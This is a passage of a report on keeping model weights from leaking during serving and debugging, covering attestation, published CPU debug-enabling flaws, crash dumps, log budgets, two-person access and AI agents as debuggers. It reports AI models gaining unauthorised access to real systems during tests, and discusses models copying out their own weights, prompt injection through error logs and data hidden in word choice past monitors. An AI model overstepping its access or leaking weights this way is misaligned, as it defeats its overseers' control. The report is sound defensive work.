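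Cloud companies sell parts of this process as a service. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes a service that verifies a machine's report and returns a token, which the customer compares with its own policy. The page also lists a known fault in which the GPU check may report a wrong measurement until someone fully stops and restarts the machine. False alarms like this could tempt an operator to relax the policy, which would also let through machines with real problems.

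Even if every check is correct, attestation certifies which program is running, not how it behaves, as *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* explains. An approved version that prints tensors to a log will still produce a valid attestation report. The operator also has to trust the hardware makers. Census Labs' *Challenging the boundaries of CC* tested attestation with Intel and NVIDIA services and found that the main steps worked as expected, but that outsiders can't independently verify the firmware on which the process depends.

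An attestation report also describes the machine only at the moment of the check. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* recommend repeating attestation regularly. If a repeated check reveals a problem, the operator can stop giving that machine keys.

### Flaws that let an attacker switch debugging on

Researchers have found ways to bypass AMD's and Intel's debug settings. Each attack requires control of the host, the part of the computer outside the protected virtual machine. A cloud provider has that control, as does anyone who has broken into its systems.

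In October 2025, Schlüter and Shinde of ETH Zurich published an attack on SEV-SNP called RMPocalypse. AMD's processors keep a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. The table normally protects itself as well, but that protection was incomplete while the processor was setting the table up. A malicious host could change an entry then, and a single eight-byte write was enough to break the security of the whole system. Among other things, the researchers turned on debugging for a virtual machine that was supposed to forbid it and forged attestation reports. AMD released firmware fixes.

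Google and Intel published a joint review of TDX in early 2026. Over about five months, their engineers found five vulnerabilities and roughly three dozen lesser weaknesses in version 1.5 of the software that enforces TDX's isolation. The most serious affected live migration, which moves a running virtual machine from one computer to another. During the move, a malicious host could turn a protected machine into a debuggable one and then read all its memory. Intel has fixed the five vulnerabilities.

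The Intel flaw is a particular problem for key release because a migration can happen long after the key server has checked the machine. The report was accurate when it was made, and the weights were already loaded by the time debugging was turned on. An operator that doesn't need live migration can set the key server's policy to reject machines that allow it, since a TDX report also includes that setting.

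Both attacks target the CPU rather than the GPU, but they could still put the weights on the GPU at risk. The driver in the confidential virtual machine holds the keys that protect traffic to and from the GPU. An attacker who can read and change the virtual machine's memory might steal those keys, or make the software copy the weights out of the GPU. Neither team demonstrated this on a GPU serving a model.

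Attestation reports include the version of the processor's security firmware, so once a flaw is known, the key server can require a patched version and keep the weights off vulnerable machines. This doesn't protect the weights before the flaw is known, and AMD's flaw could also have let an attacker forge the report.

### Hardware debug ports and management controllers

Some debugging routes bypass the server's main software, including JTAG, a common type of hardware debug port. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA's GPUs disable JTAG in confidential mode. In that mode, a repair technician with the right cable could not use the port to read the weights.

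The management controller is a more practical route for an attacker because staff can reach it over a network, and on an ordinary server it can give them full control of the machine. In confidential mode, NVIDIA's GPUs block every path from the controller to customers' data and let it read only general information about the card's health.

The controller can still change the GPU's settings. Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker can use it to turn confidential mode off or install different firmware, although the GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Turning confidential mode off would remove the protection at the next start, but the next attestation report would reveal the change, and a key server that checks the report would not send the key. If the operator loads the weights without such a check, the model can run on an unprotected GPU.

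NVIDIA's guarantees don't cover physical attacks on the chip itself. The GPU blocks access to its memory but doesn't encrypt the contents, so anyone who can open the chip package and probe the connections inside can read the weights. Gu and colleagues describe such attacks as highly impractical. An intelligence service with access to a data centre might still think the effort worthwhile for a model worth billions of dollars.

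Apple tries to detect tampering before a server goes into use. At the factory, it takes high-resolution images of a PCC node's components, seals the server and activates a switch that detects opening. Staff check each node again at the data centre, with an observer from outside Apple present, and the node receives the certificate it needs to handle requests only after this check. A laboratory could likewise give the key to its model weights only to machines that have passed inspection. But Apple accepts that a determined attacker may compromise a few nodes, which could be enough to steal an entire model.

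## What the rule demands of the people who run the service

Engineers find faults by reading logs, dumps and memory, so a rule that lets data leave only through the API changes their daily work. Existing security requirements for AI companies cover parts of this work, mostly without mentioning the tools involved.

### Published requirements

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) comes closest to a legal requirement. Companies that make general-purpose AI (GPAI) can follow this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. It requires them to protect a model's weights until the weights are published or securely deleted, so it covers models that customers reach only through an API.

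Several measures in the Code's security appendix would restrict crash dumps, telemetry and debuggers, though the appendix doesn't mention them. A company has to keep a registry of every device and location that stores weights, encrypt stored weights, and decrypt them only into memory that loses its contents without power. An ordinary GPU core dump, unencrypted on a disk that isn't in the registry, would violate all three requirements. The Code also calls for an alert when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device. A company laptop is usually managed, so copying a dump to one might not trigger the alert.

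The Code requires a security review, by people or automated tools, to look for data leakage in any software interface that can reach the weights. It gives output rate limiting as an example of how to harden these interfaces. Companies must explicitly authorise each person and program with access, and review the list at least every six months. The appendix doesn't specify whether a logging library or profiler counts as an interface. Both can run inside the process that holds the weights, so a careful company would include them.

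Some of the Code's other measures create side outputs. Companies have to install intrusion-detection tools on all networks and devices. These tools often run with high privileges and send records to a central server. Teams that test a model for dangerous abilities should also get access, where appropriate, to its activations and gradients (numbers that show how changing each weight would change a result). The formal rule would forbid both without an authorised release. Under the Code, companies should consider the security risk of this access and protect it accordingly.

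The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues doesn't name dumps, telemetry or debuggers either. Its bandwidth cap would limit all of them, and its ban on interactive coding near the weights would presumably rule out typing commands into a debugger there.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper on design principles by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI laboratory Anthropic, contains the clearest warnings. It says that memory dumps and performance counters on AI chips could bypass the hardware's isolation. It also says that if a machine in debug mode can decrypt the weights, someone can probably decrypt them outside the protected hardware too. The paper calls for the model's owner to be able to check that the serving software doesn't log or copy weights outside the protected area. It describes how to build such a system but doesn't commit Anthropic to running its own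 service this way.

The laboratories' own statements are more general. Anthropic's 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards, the protections it introduced for models that might help people make biological or chemical weapons, lists limits on outgoing bandwidth, controls on software changes and on the software staff can run, and two-party authorisation. The bandwidth limits would slow the theft of a dump, regardless of the policy on creating dumps. OpenAI's framework (2026) explains how the company's practices align with the EU Code and a Californian law on frontier AI.

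### A memory fault at night

Suppose one replica of the 1 TB model from the earlier examples runs on 16 GPUs, and at 3 a.m. a GPU function tries to read an address outside the program's memory. The replica stops, and other replicas take over its traffic while the on-call engineer looks for the cause.

In this example, someone turned on full GPU dumps months ago to fix another bug. The driver writes an 80 GB file, of which 62.5 GB is weights. The engineer moves it to a shared folder and then to a laptop, which takes at least 11 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The debugger then shows which function failed. The engineer needed only a few lines of text, but a sixteenth of the model is now on a server disk, in a shared folder and on a laptop, and perhaps in the backups of all three.

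| Step | Ordinary practice in this example | Practice under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Restore service | Restart the replica | The same |
| Record the fault | Full dump of the GPU's memory | A short text record from NVIDIA's `log_only` option |
| Find the cause | Open the dump on a laptop | Reproduce the fault on a test server with dummy weights |
| If that fails | Attach a debugger to a production server | Debug the real model in a sealed environment |
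| Data that leaves | 80 GB | About ten lines of text, and later perhaps a two-page report |

An operator who doesn't use `log_only` can create a dump that leaves out GPU memory, but should keep the dump inside the protected area because it still contains the registers.

Leaving even these limited dumps on everywhere would slow the service, so the operator could turn them on for only one server in 20. If the fault strikes at random, it will happen about 20 times on average before one of these servers records it. A fault that happens once a day would therefore take almost three weeks on average to record. The operator can shorten the wait by turning the dumps on for more servers after the first unexplained crash.

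Builds that include more debugging information can make up for some of the missing data. vLLM's standard build leaves out the information that links GPU code to lines of source code, to keep the files small. Kaichao You recommends compiling vLLM with this information so that a dump can identify the exact line that failed, even without a copy of GPU memory.

### Reproducing the fault with dummy weights

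vLLM has an option, `--load-format dummy`, that starts a server without loading the real weights. The tensors have their normal sizes but contain random numbers. vLLM's troubleshooting guide recommends the option for checking whether loading is what makes a server slow to start. It could also help with crashes, because engineers can use full dumps and live debuggers on a dummy server without exposing the model.

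The engineers would send the test server requests with the same lengths and combinations as those running when the fault occurred. If the error trace points to a recorded sequence of GPU operations, the guide suggests turning off recording with `--enforce-eager`. The operations then run separately, which helps identify the one that failed. Once engineers know which function failed, they can often test it in a small separate program, as Kaichao You recommends for harder faults.

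One of Kaichao You's examples shows why debugging with random weights can work. The bug in vLLM's function for encoding token positions came from an assumption that two sizes in a model's configuration were equal. They differed in GLM-4.5V, an openly published model, so the function accessed memory it shouldn't have. The fault depended on the configuration, so it should have occurred with random weights too.

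Other faults depend on what the weights contain:

| Fault | What triggers it | Would dummy weights reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumption about tensor sizes | The model's configuration | Yes |
| Running out of GPU memory | Tensor sizes and the mix of requests | Usually |
| Two operations running in the wrong order | Timing and load | Sometimes |
| Too many tokens sent to one expert in a mixture-of-experts model | The model's choice of experts | Often not |
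| A number too large for its format | The values of weights and activations | Rarely |
| A damaged weights file | The file itself | No |
| A faulty chip or cable | One particular machine | Yes, on that machine |

More realistic dummy weights would reproduce more of these faults. The operator could give the random numbers in each matrix the same average and spread as the real weights. For 2,000 matrices, with two 4-byte numbers each, this would release 16 KB of information about the model. The operator could list this as an authorised release and reuse the same averages and spreads for every later fault.

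### A sealed environment for the real weights

For the remaining faults, the operator keeps a few servers that hold the real weights but have no outgoing connection. RAND's SL3 option of a closed, isolated room would allow ordinary debuggers and full dumps. Under the much stricter SL5 draft, engineers would have to write each diagnostic program elsewhere, have it tested and signed, and then send it in, so a simple check of one tensor could take hours.

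Only a written report leaves the sealed environment, and only after someone who didn't work on the fault has read it. Two pages of plain text come to about 5 KB. Even if every character secretly encoded a byte of the model, 100 such reports a year would leak 500 KB, or one part in two million of a 1 TB model. For other work near the weights, Thiergart and colleagues likewise recommend that software inside the protected area extract the necessary information before anything leaves.

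The key that decrypts the weights is only 32 bytes, small enough to hide easily in a report, so the operator should erase it from the servers before engineers start work. The reviewer should also check any code that leaves with the report, since a long table of numbers in a bug fix could contain weights. It is safer to describe the fix in words and have another engineer write the code outside.

### Logs and metrics with a budget

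A strict cap on outgoing data leaves little room for ordinary logs. RAND's SL4 example allows 5 percent of the weights' size a year, or 50 GB for a 1 TB model. With 1,000 servers, each could send

50 GB ÷ 1,000 ÷ 365 ≈ 137 KB a day,

which is 685 log lines of 200 bytes, or one every two minutes. Even that assumes the answers to customers use none of the allowance.

The operator can save most of this allowance by logging times, lengths and customer numbers on a separate machine that receives only requests and answers. The serving machines then need to report only events that nobody can see from outside, such as a failed GPU. Each report should have fixed fields: a time, a server number, an event code from a list and perhaps a few rounded numbers. A separate program, which the serving software can't change, rejects everything else.

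Each new metric needs a review before engineers can use it. The reviewer first checks whether software could calculate the metric from requests and answers alone. If it could, it belongs on the outside machine. If not, the reviewer limits how many values it can take and how often the server sends it. Suppose a server reports a delay once a minute as one of 32 ranges, which takes 5 bits. Across 1,000 servers, malicious code could use this metric to send

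1,000 × 1,440 × 5 bits ÷ 8 = 900 KB a day,

and a 1 TB model would take about 3,000 years. But if reviewers approved 1,000 such metrics, the time would fall to three years, or about ten weeks after sixteenfold compression. The operator therefore has to track the total as well as each metric, and remove old metrics to make room for new ones.

Crash dumps should be off by default, but engineers will sometimes turn them on to fix a bug. An automatic check at every restart can compare the server's dump, debugger and logging settings with the approved ones, so the operator doesn't depend on engineers remembering to change them back.

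### Emergency access for two people

Apple allows no emergency access to its Private Cloud Compute servers. An AI lab might keep such access for failures that threaten the whole service, provided no one can use it alone.

The SL5 draft builds on a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards institute. One control requires two authorised people to approve sensitive commands, and NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. The draft adds that, for operations on the weights, at least one of the two must belong to the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. Software should enforce the rule, for example by giving each person only part of a key. NIST also tells organisations to consider the risks of requiring two approvals when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. The failure of an AI service that hospitals or power companies rely on might need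 such a response, though a chatbot failure rarely will.

The rule costs staff time. If nobody should be on call more than one week in six, a rota with one person needs six people, whereas a rota with two needs 12. Adding people to the rota also adds possible insiders. Using Nevo's assumption that each person is 98 percent certain not to leak the weights, the chance that at least one of the 12 would is about 22 percent. If any two dishonest people could work together, the chance that the group contains such a pair is

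1 − 0.98¹² − 12 × 0.02 × 0.98¹¹ ≈ 2.3 percent.

This assumes that their choices are independent, which may not be true if one intelligence service recruits both.

At the end of the debugging session, staff should wipe the machine by resetting the GPUs, deleting the disk's contents and reinstalling the approved software. Otherwise an engineer could leave behind a dump or a setting that lets debuggers attach. Because wiping destroys evidence, the operator first needs to save a record of every command. That record must leave out the debugger's output, which could contain weights.

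### Files for hardware vendors

When engineers suspect a fault in the driver or the chip, the vendor may ask for a dump. The company can instead send the text record of the fault, the software versions and a small program that triggers the fault with random numbers. According to Kaichao You, the driver produces no GPU dump for some hardware errors, such as a faulty link between GPUs. In those cases, the vendor has to work from other records anyway.

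If the vendor needs to see the real model running, its engineer should come to the sealed environment. The SL5 draft requires a fully vetted employee to escort visiting vendors at all times in the rooms that hold protected systems, and a log of everything the vendors do. Sending the vendor a full dump would be much harder to control. Under the EU Code, the vendor's server would have to appear in the company's registry of places that store weights, but the company couldn't check who had opened the dump.

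The company should also destroy failed disks rather than send them back for replacement, because a disk removed from a server can still hold an old dump years later.

### Searching for planted tensors

An operator can test these measures by planting tensors it can recognise. NIST's control on data theft requires organisations to test whether data can get out, and the SL5 draft adopts it without setting a frequency. One way to run such a test is:

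1. Fill a test model with random numbers generated from a secret starting number, so that the testers can reproduce every value.
2. Run the model on ordinary servers, with the same logging, monitoring and backup systems as the real service.
3. Cause crashes, hangs, failed loads and memory shortages, and have engineers investigate them as usual.
4. Search every place where side outputs can end up, including log stores, error-reporting services, shared folders, backups, laptops and files sent to vendors.

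The test model is worthless, so a leak during the test does no harm. The testers can also be almost certain that a match is real. A sequence of 16 random bytes, or eight 16-bit weights, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. If they search a petabyte of data for a billion planted sequences, the expected number of false matches is

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ ÷ (3.4 × 10³⁸) ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

The search has to cover every form the weights might take, including other number formats, compressed files and the rounded decimals that PyTorch prints. In base64 text, the same bytes can appear in three ways, depending on where they start.

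A planted-tensor test finds only accidental leaks, since a thief would encrypt the data first. To measure deliberate leaks, the company can ask a team of its staff to send out as much of the test model as they can in a week, then compare the number of bytes sent with its cap. The EU Code calls for frequent attack exercises of this general kind where the risk justifies them.

### Longer outages and missing evidence

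The strongest practical objection to the rule is that engineers will take longer to fix the service. For most faults, the delay slows diagnosis without affecting customers, because engineers can restart a server or return to an older version without knowing the cause. The delay matters more when a fault hits every replica and the older version too, because customers then have no service while engineers wait for a second approver or work in the sealed environment. No study appears to have measured how much longer such outages would last.

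A long outage could also lead a laboratory to drop its ban on dumps, much as Microsoft stopped replacing its signing keys after an outage. This is a good reason to practise with dummy weights and the sealed environment before engineers need them.

Keeping too few logs could also leave investigators without evidence, as happened at Microsoft, where they had no old logs to check. Laboratories are moving towards collecting more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a plan for an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company keeps central logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's report of the same name, notes that in August monitoring after the fact still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive computer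 clusters.

The two aims conflict less if the company separates records of actions from copies of data. Investigators mostly need to know who logged in, which commands they ran and who opened or copied each file, and none of this requires tensor values. At 500 bytes per record and 10,000 records a day, ten years of access records take up about 18 GB, so there is little reason to delete them. Detailed logs that might contain tensors can stay inside the protected area, where investigators can search them and take out only their findings. A central store that collected those logs from every server would need the same protection as the weights.

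### Insiders who can change the approved list

The key server gives the key only to approved software, so an insider who can change the list of approved versions can add one that leaks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone who can edit the key server's policy can in effect decrypt the model. In their example, someone steals an administrator account at a cloud company, finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the policy to allow their own requests, and decrypts the weights.

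A paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic discusses several places to put the key server. A cloud company's own service is the most convenient but carries the risk from the cloud account. A server that the model's owner builds and runs removes that risk, but a mistake in checking attestation reports could be just as serious. RAND's top two levels in effect require a key server inside the protected hardware, which is also hard to build. For especially risky models, the paper suggests keeping the key server offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

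None of this helps if one person can approve a new version. The operator should require approval from two teams that don't report to the same manager. Each team should build the software from source, and the two should compare results. A fixed delay before a new version can receive the key would give others time to notice a bad change. Removing a version should take effect at once. Otherwise, an attacker can run an old approved version with a known flaw, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn about.

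The delay also holds back urgent repairs. Engineers can return to an older approved version while they wait, unless it has the same fault. If they can skip the delay in an emergency, a dishonest insider can create an emergency to avoid the delay.

### AI agents as debuggers

An engineer can now hand an investigation to an AI agent, a model that runs commands and reads the results by itself. The agent can do anything the engineer can unless the operator gives it a separate account with fewer permissions. The EU Code treats models as possible insiders that might copy out their own weights, and calls for running them in isolated environments. Thiergart and colleagues recognise the same danger, but the first version of their draft has no measures specifically for it.

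Several incidents in 2026 show that agents can exceed their permitted access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking part in security tests without their usual safeguards, and a wrong setting in another company's test environment let them reach the internet. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems in August, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal testing. These agents were doing security tests, not debugging, and neither account mentions stolen weights. But a debugging agent on a production server would start with much more access to the weights than these agents had.

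Agents also create a new side output, because everything an agent reads becomes part of its input. If it prints a tensor in a debugger, the values go to the servers that run the agent and perhaps into their logs. When the agent comes from another company, that company receives the values. The amounts are small. An agent that reads a million tokens a day takes in about 4 MB of text, enough for roughly 300,000 printed weights, or about one in three million of the weights in a trillion-weight model. A decryption key in the same output would matter much more. The agent could also run a command that copies a whole file without the agent reading any of it.

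An outsider might influence the agent through the logs. Error messages can include text from a customer's request, so an attacker could write a request that causes an error and contains instructions for whichever agent investigates it. Thiergart and colleagues warn that hostile text in model inputs and code can mislead AI systems, and that nobody can yet detect it reliably. Fixed log fields help here too, because they leave no room for a customer's text.

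An agent shouldn't count as one of the two people who approve emergency access. Two agents that use the same model are a poor substitute for two people, because the same instruction may mislead both. Human approvers also need time to read what they approve, and an agent can produce requests faster than anyone can check them.

OpenAI monitors all use of its Astra model as an agent, including in training and testing. The monitors read the model's reasoning and trigger a security response when they detect a risky action. This monitoring conflicts with the formal rule if the reasoning leaves the protected area, because hidden reasoning reveals more about the weights than the final answer does. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the hidden reasoning from answers before they leave the protected area, to save bandwidth. The operator can monitor the reasoning and still follow the rule by running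 the monitor inside the protected area and letting out only its alarms.

Agents could make the rule easier to follow, because they can do much of the slow work of reproducing faults on dummy weights, where they have no secrets to leak. An agent could also work in the sealed environment, so no person sees the tensors. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a similar division for research, in which a powerful model inside sends out only a general plan and less capable models outside carry it out. The agent's reports would still need limits on their length and number, because a model can hide data in its choice of words. At one hidden bit per token, a 1,000-token report could carry 125 bytes, which is enough for a decryption key but far too little for the weights.
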